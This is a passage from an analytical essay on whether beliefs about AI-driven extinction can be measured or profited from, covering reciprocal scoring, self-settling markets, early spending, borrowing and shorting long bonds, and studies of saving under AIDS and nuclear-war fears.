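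In reciprocal scoring, the organizer divides forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. The danger is that once everyone expects a particular answer, nobody gains by giving a different one. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they agree. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, but they could also all run a quick search and answer 100 million, or do nothing and answer zero.

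The lazy answers stop being stable if the other forecasters know that at least one person will always do the work, and if everyone who does the work expects to reach the same conclusion. A forecaster with private evidence has another reason to withhold it, because the other team may not know about it. Karger and colleagues answer that a large team is unlikely to miss the evidence. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

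They also ran an experiment in June 2021, in which 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the actual results, another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group for prizes drawn at random. On the main measure, typical accuracy was about the same in the first two groups and higher than in the control group. On a second measure, which also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, the group scored on actual results did slightly better.

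This is good evidence that people work just as hard when someone scores them against experts, but it is weaker evidence about extinction. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the actual results, which came in within a month. Participants who tried to match the panel were therefore trying to match people who had a reason to be accurate. On a question about extinction, neither the participants nor the panel would have a prize that depended on the actual result.

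Srinivasan and colleagues build a similar idea into a market that settles itself. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the market has a small chance of closing, and the last forecast then stands in for the truth. Everyone except the last few traders, who get a flat fee, receives

payment = r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

where q is the trader's forecast, q₀ is the one before it and r is the last one. Suppose the forecast stands at 2%, a trader moves it to 5%, and the market pays $1,000 for each point of score. She earns about $26 if the last forecast is 6%, and loses about $12 if it is back at 2%. If everyone lazily repeats the previous forecast, they all earn nothing.

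The mathematical result is that each trader does best by being honest if the others are honest and the last trader has seen enough additional evidence. It assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly, and have evidence that is independent of the other traders' evidence, given the truth. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also warns that traders must not care about the outcome and that their forecasts must not affect it, and notes that the last trader is extremely powerful. All of these assumptions are hard to meet for extinction. People care whether they live, a high forecast might lead governments to act, and most forecasters have read the same few arguments about AI.

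*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more skeptical and compares a market settled on its own final price to a bubble with no fundamental value. In one case it describes, researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate and, when the replications took too long, paid traders according to the final prices. The market got 75% of the outcomes right, but the traders had expected payment based on the actual replications, so their success doesn't show that a self-settling market works. Srinivasan and colleagues had not yet tested their design on people when they published it.

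But forecasters have used reciprocal scoring on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, the figure mentioned earlier, and the AI experts' median was 3%. The tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, so it would have counted humanity as extinct if only the 80 people in Hanson's refuge survived.

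Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five AI experts were in that group. If people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting the distant future, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers.

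Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. A low score may therefore show only that someone misjudged the other forecasters, not that she misjudged AI. The two sides also barely changed each other's minds in four months of discussion, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that traders start with the same beliefs and differ only in their evidence.

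*The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, concludes that the tournament wasn't really an incentive-based market, and that at some point we have to trust reasonable people with good records to be honest. Their short-term forecasts can at least be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Forecasters who were more accurate across all 38 questions were as worried about extinction as the others.

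## Whether borrowing and spending can profit from a belief in extinction

Someone who thinks the yearly extinction risk is higher than markets assume may not need a new contract or an optimist to bet against. She can spend money now that she would otherwise save for years she may not live to see. Chow and colleagues suggested this in January 2023 to readers who thought markets were wrong about AI. They also suggested selling long-term government bonds short to bet that interest rates would rise.

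Spending early is worthwhile even if nobody else ever becomes worried, because the benefit is the spending itself. The short sale helps the seller only if rates rise early enough for them to use the profit before extinction.

### What earlier spending is worth

Consider a woman who lives off her savings, has no heirs and has logarithmic utility. Her impatience is 1% a year, and her ordinary risk of death is 2% a year at every age. She spends a fixed share k of her wealth W each year, and the rest earns the real interest rate r. Adding up her satisfaction from all future years, weighted by impatience and by the chance that she is still alive, gives

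ln(kW)/θ + (r − k)/θ²

where θ is the sum of her impatience and all her risks of death. A higher k raises the first term, because she spends more today, and lowers the second, because less is left for later. The total is largest when k equals θ. She should therefore spend 3% of her wealth a year if she sees no risk of extinction, and 4% if she believes h is 1%. The interest rate makes no difference to this share.

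If she has $1 million, the belief raises her first-year spending from $30,000 to $40,000. Her wealth then shrinks faster, and after about 29 years she spends less than she would have under the old plan. If h really is 1%, she has a 42% chance of living that long.

Her gain is the fraction x by which her spending under the old plan would have to be higher in every year to make her as well off as she is under the new plan.

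ln(1 + x) = ln(θ/k) − (θ − k)/θ = ln(4/3) − 1/4 ≈ 0.038

The answer is about 3.8%. She spends a third more at first, but most of the benefit disappears because she will probably live long enough to have less to spend later. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs. Its last column shows her loss, measured the same way, if she acts on the belief but there is no risk of extinction.

| Believed yearly extinction risk (h) | Chance within ten years | Share of wealth spent each year | Gain if the belief is right | Loss if there is no risk |
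|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 4% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 18% | 5% | 12% | 14% |
| 7% | 50% | 10% | 66% | 68% |

Hubinger's estimate is close to the second row, so someone who shares it has a modest reason to change her plans. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate should spend about $50 more a year for every $1 million she owns. Nobody else would notice either change, but if everyone made the same change, the interest rate would rise by h.

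The motive is much stronger for people who are nearly certain of doom. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom on a computer science professor who put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99%. When Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, the professor avoided the question. A 99% chance in ten years implies an h of about 46% a year. With the same impatience and ordinary death risk as in the example, he should spend almost half of his wealth every year, which would be worth more than a sixfold increase in spending. If he saves normally, he has much more to explain than someone who puts the chance at 10%.

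The results also depend on how much people enjoy spending money quickly. Mowshowitz argues in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a month but feels empty after that. A lower elasticity of substitution captures part of this. If σ is 0.5 and the interest rate is 2%, believing that h is 1% raises the woman's spending from 2.5% of her wealth to 3%. Her gain is then 2.9%, compared with 3.8% at the higher elasticity.

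### Workers and their future wages

Most people of working age have more wealth in future wages than in savings. Suppose a worker has saved $60,000 and expects to earn $48,000 a year after tax for 35 years. At an interest rate of 2%, her future wages are worth about $1.2 million today, which makes her total wealth $1.26 million. With the same impatience and death risk as before, she would normally spend $37,800 a year and save the rest of her pay. If she believes h is 1%, she should spend $50,400, slightly more than she earns. She can cover the difference from her savings for years without a loan.

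If she believes h is 7%, she should spend $126,000 in the first year. Her savings would run out within months, and she would then have to borrow against her wages. Borrowing limits therefore matter most to people with the most extreme beliefs.

Fear of AI can also be a reason to save more. If the worker thinks AI will halve the value of her future wages, her total wealth is only $660,000, and even with an h of 1% she should spend $26,400 a year. Except in cases like this, *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests multiplying normal retirement saving by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement. Someone who would normally save 20% of her income, and who sees a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive by then, would save 10%. If that AI meant extinction, logarithmic utility would give 11%, so the rule is a good approximation.

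People who expect AI to make them rich may also stop saving. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes the family of Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI. They were taking an extra, very expensive vacation and not saving for college, because they expected AI to become smarter than most humans.

### The trouble with loans

The ideal loan for a pessimist would be large, long-term and unsecured, with no payments due until the end of the term. Lenders rarely offer such loans because they worry about ordinary default, and a borrower who doubts that the world will last has less reason than most to prepare for repayment.

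The loans that do exist usually cost more than savings earn. Suppose someone has no savings, spends a steady wage, and has the same impatience and death risk as before. If she had no fear of extinction, she would borrow at a real interest rate below 3%. If she believes h is 1%, her limit rises to 4%. If her bank charges 10% after inflation, she would have to believe h is at least 7%, which means a chance of extinction within ten years of about 50% or more. A pessimist with less extreme views can therefore be right to spend her savings early and still refuse every loan she is offered.

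To profit, the borrower also needs a loan that falls due after extinction. Someone who borrows until 2030 and dies with everyone else in 2032 will have repaid the whole debt, even though she was right to worry. If h is 7%, a five-year loan has a 70% chance of falling due before extinction.

Mowshowitz advises worried people against large debts for this reason. He asks whether someone who borrows until 2033 really has more to spend, given that she must prepare to repay the loan. As with Yudkowsky's bet, she gains nothing if she sets the full amount aside, but she can instead spend the loan and repay it from later wages. She might then lose her job and still owe the money.

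Mowshowitz makes an exception for mortgages, which can be long and cheap, with a fixed rate. Suppose the woman who would accept a 3% loan if she had no fear of extinction borrows $200,000 at that rate and repays it in equal instalments over 30 years. If h is 1%, the instalments she expects to pay are worth about $176,000 to her today, so she gains up to $24,000. At a rate of 4%, she would gain almost nothing. She also has to spend the money on something she can enjoy soon, which rules out buying a house, because a house provides most of its benefits over decades. She could instead borrow against a house she already owns, but she could lose her home if the world survives and she can't keep up the payments.

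Overestimating the risk of extinction is costly even without debt. The woman with $1 million who believes h is 7% starts by spending $100,000 a year. If she lives another 30 years and her savings earn 2%, she will then be spending about $9,000 a year, compared with about $22,000 had she ignored the danger. Mowshowitz recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation who planned for nuclear war famously did not pay into their retirement accounts, fearing a war that did not come.

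He points out that Americans can empty a retirement account early, in about a week, if they pay tax and a 10% penalty. A saver worried about extinction can therefore keep contributing until she sees a warning. If her employer matches her contributions, the match may be worth far more than the penalty. But if extinction comes without warning, she will never get to spend the money in the account.

### Selling long bonds short

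An investor who shorts a bond, like one who shorts a share, profits if the price falls. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. An inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in 20 years has a duration of about 20. If its real yield rises from 2.5% to 3.5%, the price of a promised dollar falls from about 61 cents to 50 cents. A $100,000 short position then gains about $18,000, slightly less than the duration suggests, because duration is exact only for small changes in yield.

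The difference is larger for big moves in interest rates. Chow and colleagues estimated that a rise of three percentage points would cut the value of a fund with a duration of 20 by 60%. For a single payment due in 20 years, the true fall is 45%. They presented their figure as a rough approximation, and a short seller would make a lot of money from a fall of either size.

Other things being equal, the yield would rise by one point only if all investors raised their estimate of h by one percentage point for the next 20 years. A 10% chance of extinction confined to the next ten years would lower the prices of the 20-year bond and a ten-year bond by only 10% each. The ten-year bond's price usually moves less for other reasons, so a pessimist who expects the danger soon may do better by shorting that bond.

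Waiting for yields to rise costs the seller money, because she owes the lender whatever the bond earns and usually pays a fee as well. Suppose the bond earns 2.5% a year after inflation, the cash from the sale earns 1%, and the fee is 0.3%. If yields don't move, she loses 1.8% a year, and after ten years she has lost as much as a one-point rise would have earned her. To break even on average, she needs at least a 10% chance each year of such a rise while there is still time to spend the profit.

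Yields may also fall before they rise. If she has put up $30,000 as collateral for her $100,000 position and the yield drops by one point, the bond gains 22% and she has less than $8,000 left. Her broker will demand more collateral and close the position if she can't provide it, in which case she earns nothing if everyone becomes frightened a month later.

Progress in AI could cause such a loss, even for a seller who is right about the technology. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term yields fell around those dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities, yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point, which would cost the seller in the example about $2,000. Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution, also predicts slightly lower yields at every maturity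 when people expect AI to automate most work.

So far, though, the trade that Chow and colleagues described has done well. By March 2026 the 30-year real yield had risen by 1.15 percentage points, enough to cut the price of a bond with a duration of 20 by about a fifth. That figure excludes the cost of holding the position. Halperin attributes the rise mainly to monetary policy, so the profit is weak evidence that investors have become more worried about AI.

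Private investors can avoid borrowing bonds by buying a fund that shorts them. Some of these funds double or triple the bet, and Chow and colleagues estimated that one of the triple funds would gain 162% if yields rose by three percentage points. But a fund that resets its bet every day can lose money even when bond prices end where they started. If bonds fall 10% one day and recover fully the next, a triple fund gains 30% and then loses a third of the new total, so its owner loses 13% of the original investment.

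Chow and colleagues accept that the market may never price in the risk if an AI takes over the world overnight. They reply that a pessimist who refuses the trade for this reason must believe both that the takeover will be very sudden and that markets are bad at anticipating it. A pessimist doesn't need beliefs that strong to refuse the trade, because the carrying cost alone can make it a bad one for someone who thinks a late warning is fairly likely. The possibility of a sudden end doesn't weaken the case for spending early.

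### Should people plan as if the world will survive?

One objection to both trades is that savings won't matter if everyone dies, so people should plan for the futures in which they survive. A reader of *You can't really bet on doom* argues that even someone who thinks the universe has a 95% chance of disappearing overnight should plan for the other 5%, in which she will want her retirement savings.

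The idea comes from card games, where a losing player assumes that the next card will be the one she needs. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, applies it to efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe, but admits that it may tempt people to rely on "comfortable improbabilities". The idea suits card games because only the final result counts. In a person's life, the years before the end matter too, and money can improve them.

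Suppose someone has $100,000 to divide between this year and a single later period, and she sees a 95% chance that everyone will die in between. She earns no interest and values spending equally in both periods if she survives. If she ignored the risk of extinction, she would keep $50,000 for later. With logarithmic utility, her best plan is to spend about $95,200 now and keep $4,800 in case she survives. Switching from the even split to this plan is worth as much to her as a 65% increase in spending in both periods.

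The objection becomes stronger if being poor later would be unbearable. Suppose she needs $20,000 in each period to live, and her satisfaction depends on the logarithm of what she spends above that. She should then keep about $22,900, almost five times as much as before. People with few savings may therefore be right to plan mostly for survival even if they are very pessimistic.

Like Berezin's advice, the objection is correct when someone chooses between investments that pay on the same date. If extinction came overnight, there would also be no time to enjoy extra spending, but a yearly risk of 1% leaves plenty of time.

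Few people would advise a dying man with no heirs to keep saving in case he miraculously recovers. But that advice would follow if, as some people might still say, enjoyment doesn't count once nobody is left to remember it.

Another argument for saving is that money could be extremely valuable if the world survives. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* suggests that the amount someone has invested when growth takes off might fix their share of the cosmos's resources for millions of years. The commenter adds that money might equally become worthless, so it isn't clear whether to take a trip to Italy now. The link between wealth and control of AI labor in Maresca's earlier model is a milder version of the same idea.

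With logarithmic utility, even a thousandfold return on savings would not change the share of wealth that someone should spend today. Each dollar saved would buy a thousand times as much, but the saver would be so much richer that each extra purchase would matter a thousandth as much. The prospect of such a return justifies saving more only if σ is above one, which is true of people for whom extra spending loses value more slowly than this as they get richer.

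Many worried people plan for a normal future without doing any such calculation. *Personal AI Planning* is by someone who works on pathogen detection and thinks AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He takes this into account at work but still saves for retirement and agrees to play at dances more than a year ahead. Habit and reputation also influence people's plans. For example, a campaigner who has emptied her pension may find it harder to persuade a policymaker that she is sensible.

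### Heirs and charities

A belief in extinction can give people with children more reason to spend early than it gives people without them. Parents save partly for their heirs, and extinction would kill their heirs too.

Suppose a parent cares about her descendants' spending as much as her own. Her ordinary risk of death then no longer affects the calculation. With an impatience of 1%, she should spend 1% of her wealth a year if she sees no risk of extinction and 2% if she believes h is 1%. If she is right that h is 1%, spending at the higher rate is equivalent to 21% more spending in every year, for her and then for her heirs, compared with 3.8% for the woman without heirs. If she is wrong and there is no risk, the family's loss is equivalent to 26% less spending in every year, and her descendants bear most of it. Parents who care less about later generations fall between her and the woman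 without heirs.

A charitable donor's choice can change more abruptly with h. Suppose a donor helps poor people, and each dollar she gives does the same amount of good however much she gives. She values doing good later as much as doing it now, and she earns 2% a year on her money. If h is 1%, a dollar kept for a year becomes about $1.01 on average after allowing for extinction, so she should wait. If h is 3%, it becomes about 99 cents, so she should give everything now. Chow and colleagues call giving now in this way "impatient philanthropy", in contrast to the economist Philip Trammell's argument that patient donors should invest for a long time before giving.

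They suggest borrowing to pay for AI safety work in particular. A donor who does this should consider the interest rate and compare what a dollar achieves now with what it could achieve later. If a dollar spent today prevents twice as much risk as one spent in ten years, borrowing may be worthwhile even at a real rate of 7%, which doubles a debt in about ten years. If the best opportunities will come only after a serious warning, she should keep some money in reserve. She also can't count on extinction to cancel the debt, because the more her work succeeds, the more likely she is to have to repay it.

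## Whether people save less when they expect to die sooner

Fear of extinction can raise interest rates only if it makes people save less. The formula in which each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds a point to the interest rate depends on this assumption. Economists can't test it on extinction itself, so they have studied people who expected to die early for other reasons, mainly AIDS and nuclear war.

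### AIDS treatment in Malawi

The best of these studies, Baranov and Kohler's *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, followed villagers in rural Malawi while free AIDS treatment spread across the country. Treatment reached clinics in the study area shortly before 2008. Few people there owned cars, so the drugs mostly helped those who lived close to a clinic that offered them. Baranov and Kohler interviewed the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010, and compared how savings changed for those who lived nearer to these clinics and those who lived farther away. In 2006, before treatment arrived, the two groups had saved about the same amount.

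On average, the villagers gave themselves a 39% chance of dying within five years, while the figure in mortality tables for people in their late thirties is about 10%. Their estimate works out to almost 10% a year, higher than the yearly risk implied by a 50% chance of extinction within ten years. The study therefore covers beliefs as bleak as those of most AI pessimists.

Living about six kilometers closer to treatment added roughly six years to how long people expected to live. By 2010 it had also raised the share of people with any savings, which was only 20% in 2006, by 10 percentage points. Total savings rose by about $30, a large sum for people who reported earning an average of $81 a year.

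Better health doesn't seem to explain the result, because savings rose at least as much among people without HIV, who gained only the knowledge that an infection would be less likely to kill them. Reported earnings didn't rise near the clinics either. Parents there might have spent more on their children's clothes if they had become richer, but they didn't.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Baranov and Kohler estimate that living six kilometers closer to a clinic raised the saving rate by three to four percentage points, but they also estimate 0.2 points for each extra year of life expectancy, which would be only 1.2 points for six years. They counted only money, such as cash and bank deposits, as savings. A broader index of housing, animals and household goods fell slightly near the clinics, so some people may have held more cash and fewer other assets.

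Baranov and Kohler point out that longer lives could in theory raise or lower saving. People who expect to reach old age have more reason to save for it, but expecting to stay healthy and keep working reduces that need. Extinction risk is simpler because it only makes each future year less likely to come, without changing how long a survivor can work.

Unlike extinction, a death from AIDS usually leaves heirs to save for, so studies of personal risk could understate how people would respond to a threat to everyone. This is less of a problem in Malawi, where treatment improved children's prospects too. Parents near a clinic spent about $2.50 more per child on education every three months, and their children completed 0.3 more years of school.

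### Other studies of personal risk

In Malawi, people's beliefs changed because their real chances of survival did, but Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors*, changed only the information people had. They told a random group of Malawians aged 45 and over about the true risks of dying, which people there tend to overestimate. A year later, this group was investing more in agriculture than people who hadn't been told. Because the group was chosen at random, the information was fairly clearly the cause. But the experiment was mainly about health, and the journal version (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on sexual behavior, reporting for example an 8% rise in abstinence.

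Chow and colleagues count the agricultural investment as saving. That is reasonable, since a farmer who buys a goat is not spending the money on herself, but she isn't lending it to anyone either. People who invest more in their own farms might even borrow more.

Evidence about education is further removed from interest rates. Chow and colleagues cite work by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey on Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This is a large difference, but the disease also makes people unable to work long before it kills them, which is another reason not to pay for a degree. A student who leaves college early may also start earning and saving sooner.

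Chow and colleagues cite a US survey by Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle that did measure saving. People who were more pessimistic about their own survival saved a smaller share of their income, even after the researchers accounted for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and socioeconomic background. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that pessimism caused the lower saving. People who find it hard to plan ahead, for example, might both save less and give gloomier answers about their survival.

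Mitchell, Hurwitz and Sade (2022) came closer to testing cause and effect by giving people information about longevity. This raised their estimates of how long they would live and their interest in saving. But when the information was their life expectancy, it affected only their choices about annuities, which pay an income for life. The wording evidently matters, and people can say they are interested in saving without actually saving more.

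Not every study finds a response. Baranov and Kohler describe a study by Rebecca Thornton in which Malawians learned whether they had HIV. The news changed their beliefs only briefly, and Thornton detected no effect on savings. A brief scare may therefore have little effect on saving even if people would respond to a lasting one.

### Fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war is closer to extinction because it threatens savers and their heirs together. *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod 1982) argues that fear of nuclear war had reduced American saving, using a model in which a war kills both savers and their heirs. Slemrod measured this fear with the "doomsday clock" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose editors set it closer to midnight when they think nuclear war is more likely.

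From 1948 to 1979, the Doomsday Clock ranged from two to twelve minutes before midnight. Slemrod controlled for changes in income, wealth and unemployment, and estimated that the private saving rate was 1.7 percentage points lower at two minutes than at twelve. Americans saved an average of 10.2% of their income in those years, so the difference would be a sixth of average private saving.

But the editors moved the clock only eight times during the period, and many other things changed around the same dates. They also set it much further from midnight in the 1970s than in the 1950s, yet Americans saved no more. Slemrod attributes this to the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which would have made a war deadlier. When he combined the clock with a count of Soviet weapons, the estimated effect was larger. But the number of weapons rose over most of the period, so the combined measure could also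 reflect other long-term changes.

Hendershott and Peek (1987), in *Private Saving in the United States*, added the clock to their own model of saving from 1952 to 1985. Using official saving figures, they found a strong link, with an estimate four times its standard error. They then corrected the figures, for example by counting contributions to government pensions as saving. The estimated effect of moving the clock from twelve minutes before midnight to two fell from 4.9% of expected labor income to 1.4%. The new estimate was 1.84 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold of about two. Much of the original link therefore came from errors in measuring saving.

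Later studies mostly support this result. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) found similar results using press coverage of nuclear war, though Slemrod didn't consider his tests conclusive. *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings* (Russett, 1994) combined the Doomsday Clock with decades of opinion polls and found that expecting war reduced saving during much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

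The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues gets several of these results backwards. It reports that Americans saved more when they thought nuclear war was more likely, but the original papers found that they saved less. The reversed result would be evidence against the draft's argument. The error may come from misreading the Doomsday Clock measure, because saving rises with the number of minutes to midnight, and more minutes mean less danger.

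*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone interviews with 431 Americans in April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, more likely to be drawing down their savings, and planned to save less. The pattern remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, which makes it harder to dismiss as the effect of a gloomy temperament. It is still a correlation, though, and people who save little for some other reason may find it comforting to say that the future is uncertain.

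### Comparing countries

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) gives the largest estimate. It compares 20 rich countries in the early 1980s, using Gallup polls that asked people how likely a world war was within ten years. In the United States, 54.5% of those with an opinion put the chance at 50% or more, and private saving was 9.6% of income. In Greece, 18.2% put it that high, and private saving was 18.9% of income. After allowing for growth, the age of the population, pensions and how many older men worked, Slemrod found that a country saved 4.1 percentage points less of its income when the share of people who put the chance at 50% or more was ten points higher. The published version (Slemrod, 1990) gives the same figure for 19 countries.

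This is too large to be plausible as a direct effect. If ten people in every hundred came to fear war and the other ninety didn't change, each of the ten would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income, but private saving in these countries averaged about 15%. Wider fear could explain part of the gap, since when more people are very worried, others are probably somewhat more worried too.

The estimate also depends on how countries are weighted. Slemrod gave more weight to countries with more people. When he counted every country equally, the effect fell by almost half, and its standard error was nearly as large as the effect. One reason may be Luxembourg, which saved 34.5% of its income even though its people feared war about as much as the Japanese did.

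Russett and Slemrod report that the share of Americans who saw at least a 50% chance of world war within ten years fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. If the relationship found across countries also held over time, this fall should have raised American saving by about nine percentage points, roughly doubling it. Instead, Americans saved less at the end of the 1980s than at the beginning.

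Slemrod also mentions a 1985 study by Russett and Miles Lackey that found no consistent link between saving and fear of war in several advanced countries. But in data on individual Americans, they found that savers who feared nuclear war saved less. Surveys of individuals seem more trustworthy here than national averages, because countries differ in many other ways.

Even an all-out nuclear war might leave survivors, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, and people who hoped to be among them had a reason to save more. That could hide part of the drop in saving caused by the danger of death. But 89% of Americans polled in 1963 thought they had no better than an even chance of living through a nuclear war, so from their point of view the threat was not very different from extinction.

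### From saving to interest rates

Even if Slemrod's American estimate is right, it doesn't imply that interest rates rose much. In his 1982 paper he calculated, holding the interest rate fixed, how saving should respond if people thought nuclear war might kill them and their heirs within 30 years. The table gives his results for a ten-point rise in the chance of such a war. The last two columns show what it would take to reduce saving by 1.7 points.

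| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fall in saving per ten-point rise | Rise in 30-year risk needed | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 5 points | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points | 9 points | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 points | 22 points | 0.8% |

According to the interest-rate formula, these yearly risks would add only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points to interest rates, so a fear big enough to eliminate a sixth of American saving could be hard to notice in bond yields.

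A fall in national saving may even mean that interest rates responded less to the shock, because a country that saves less also invests less. Firms may also have their own reasons to cut investment. Slemrod notes that nuclear war would destroy factories as well as people, so the threat of war makes long-lived projects less attractive, and weaker demand for loans lowers interest rates. This effect matters most if companies would still have to repay their debts after the war. Extinction would cancel the debt along with the project, so the risk of extinction gives firms less reason to cut borrowing at a given interest rate.

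The people in these studies also have little direct influence on bond prices. A Malawian villager with $30 in cash doesn't buy US government bonds, and most Americans who answer telephone surveys own them only through a pension fund, if at all. The fund manager invests their contributions regardless of her own view of extinction risk. If millions of households paid less into their pensions, funds would buy fewer bonds and yields would tend to rise, but this could take years. The evidence supports the first step of the interest-rate argument, that people save less when they expect to die sooner, better than it supports the link between household saving and bond yields.

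### The stock market in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis gives more direct evidence of what investors expected. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Richard Burdekin and Pierre Siklos studied daily share prices from Canada and Mexico alongside American prices. Chow and colleagues report that Burdekin and Siklos concluded investors saw very little risk of the crisis ending in nuclear war.

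That conclusion may be right, but share prices alone can't establish it. If missiles kill everyone, cash will be as useless as shares, so an investor who fears an attack gains from selling only if she spends the money first.

An investor who expected to die in a year could spend much of her money on things she enjoys, but with only a week left she could do little beyond having some expensive dinners. Few people would therefore sell shares to spend the money in that last week, and prices could stay almost the same whether investors saw a 10% chance of annihilation or none.

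Investors in 1962 do seem to have priced in the risk of a smaller war. Chow and colleagues describe a study by David Finer, which found that shares in American companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba fell further during the crisis than shares in other companies. Finer identified the more exposed companies using intelligence assessments that were secret at the time, but investors could have judged the exposure from a map.

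Only a limited attack can explain this difference, because total annihilation would make every company worthless. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a strike that destroys the exposed companies and leaves the others unharmed. Ignoring any change in the value of money, exposed shares should fall 2% further than the rest. If investors also see a 10% chance that everyone dies, the gap grows only to about 2.2%. Finer's result is evidence that investors took the missiles seriously rather than ignoring the war. But it fits almost any belief about the chance of a war that would have killed everyone.

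Bond yields during such a short crisis would also be hard to interpret, because selling a bond for cash is no more useful than selling a share. Fear of a limited war can lower yields if investors buy government debt because it seems safer than shares, or raise them if investors sell it because they expect wartime inflation. A danger that lasts for years, as most forecasts of extinction from AI assume, gives people more time to spend their savings, so it should affect bond yields more than a two-week crisis.

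## Whether bond yields can separate fear of extinction from other forces

A lasting fear of extinction should raise bond yields, but so should faster growth or heavier borrowing. To isolate the effect of fear, an observer has to subtract the effects of the other causes, which works only if interest rates respond to them much as theory predicts. Economists can check this for growth because forecasters regularly publish growth forecasts.

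### How closely interest rates follow growth

In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the same ten years. They used yields on inflation-linked bonds where a country had them. For a larger group of countries, they subtracted inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. In both cases they subtracted an estimate of the risk that the government would default.

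Real interest rates rose with expected growth in every comparison. With inflation-linked bonds, one extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 0.60 to 0.65 points higher, and growth explained 21% to 27% of the variation in rates. In the larger sample, the difference was 0.19 points, and growth explained about 1%. When Chow and colleagues compared changes over time instead of levels, the average effect was 0.53 points, and growth explained between 1% and 10%. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version also finds a positive link between real rates and both expected growth and the growth that followed.

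In the interest-rate formula, each additional percentage point of growth raises interest rates by 1/σ points. An effect of 0.53 implies a σ of about 1.9, near the top of the usual range. With that effect, growth of 30% a year would add about 16 points to interest rates. But Chow and colleagues excluded extreme values by dropping cases in which the growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so their estimates come from small changes and may not apply to explosive growth.

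The unexplained variation is a bigger problem for anyone looking for fear of extinction in bond yields. Suppose real rates typically differ from their average by 1.5 points. If growth explains 27% of the variation, predictions based on expected growth will still typically miss the rate by 1.3 points. That is more than the 1.05 points Hubinger's estimate would add to the ten-year rate.

Chow and colleagues also plotted real rates against the growth that actually followed in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. The charts contain less evidence than the number of dots suggests. American inflation-linked yields go back only to 1999, so the 20-year comparison has at most four starting years, from 1999 to 2002, and the resulting periods all share 17 years. A planned test of cause and effect, based on patent announcements, was still unfinished in 2023.

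Nobody can run the same regressions for extinction without a long series of surveys asking bond investors how likely they think it is.

### Yields around 30 AI releases

Another approach is to watch yields during a few weeks in which investors learn something about AI. Slow influences such as an ageing population hardly change in that time, and unrelated news should roughly cancel out over many dates. Andrews and Farboodi did this for their 30 release dates, which run from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 and cover Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

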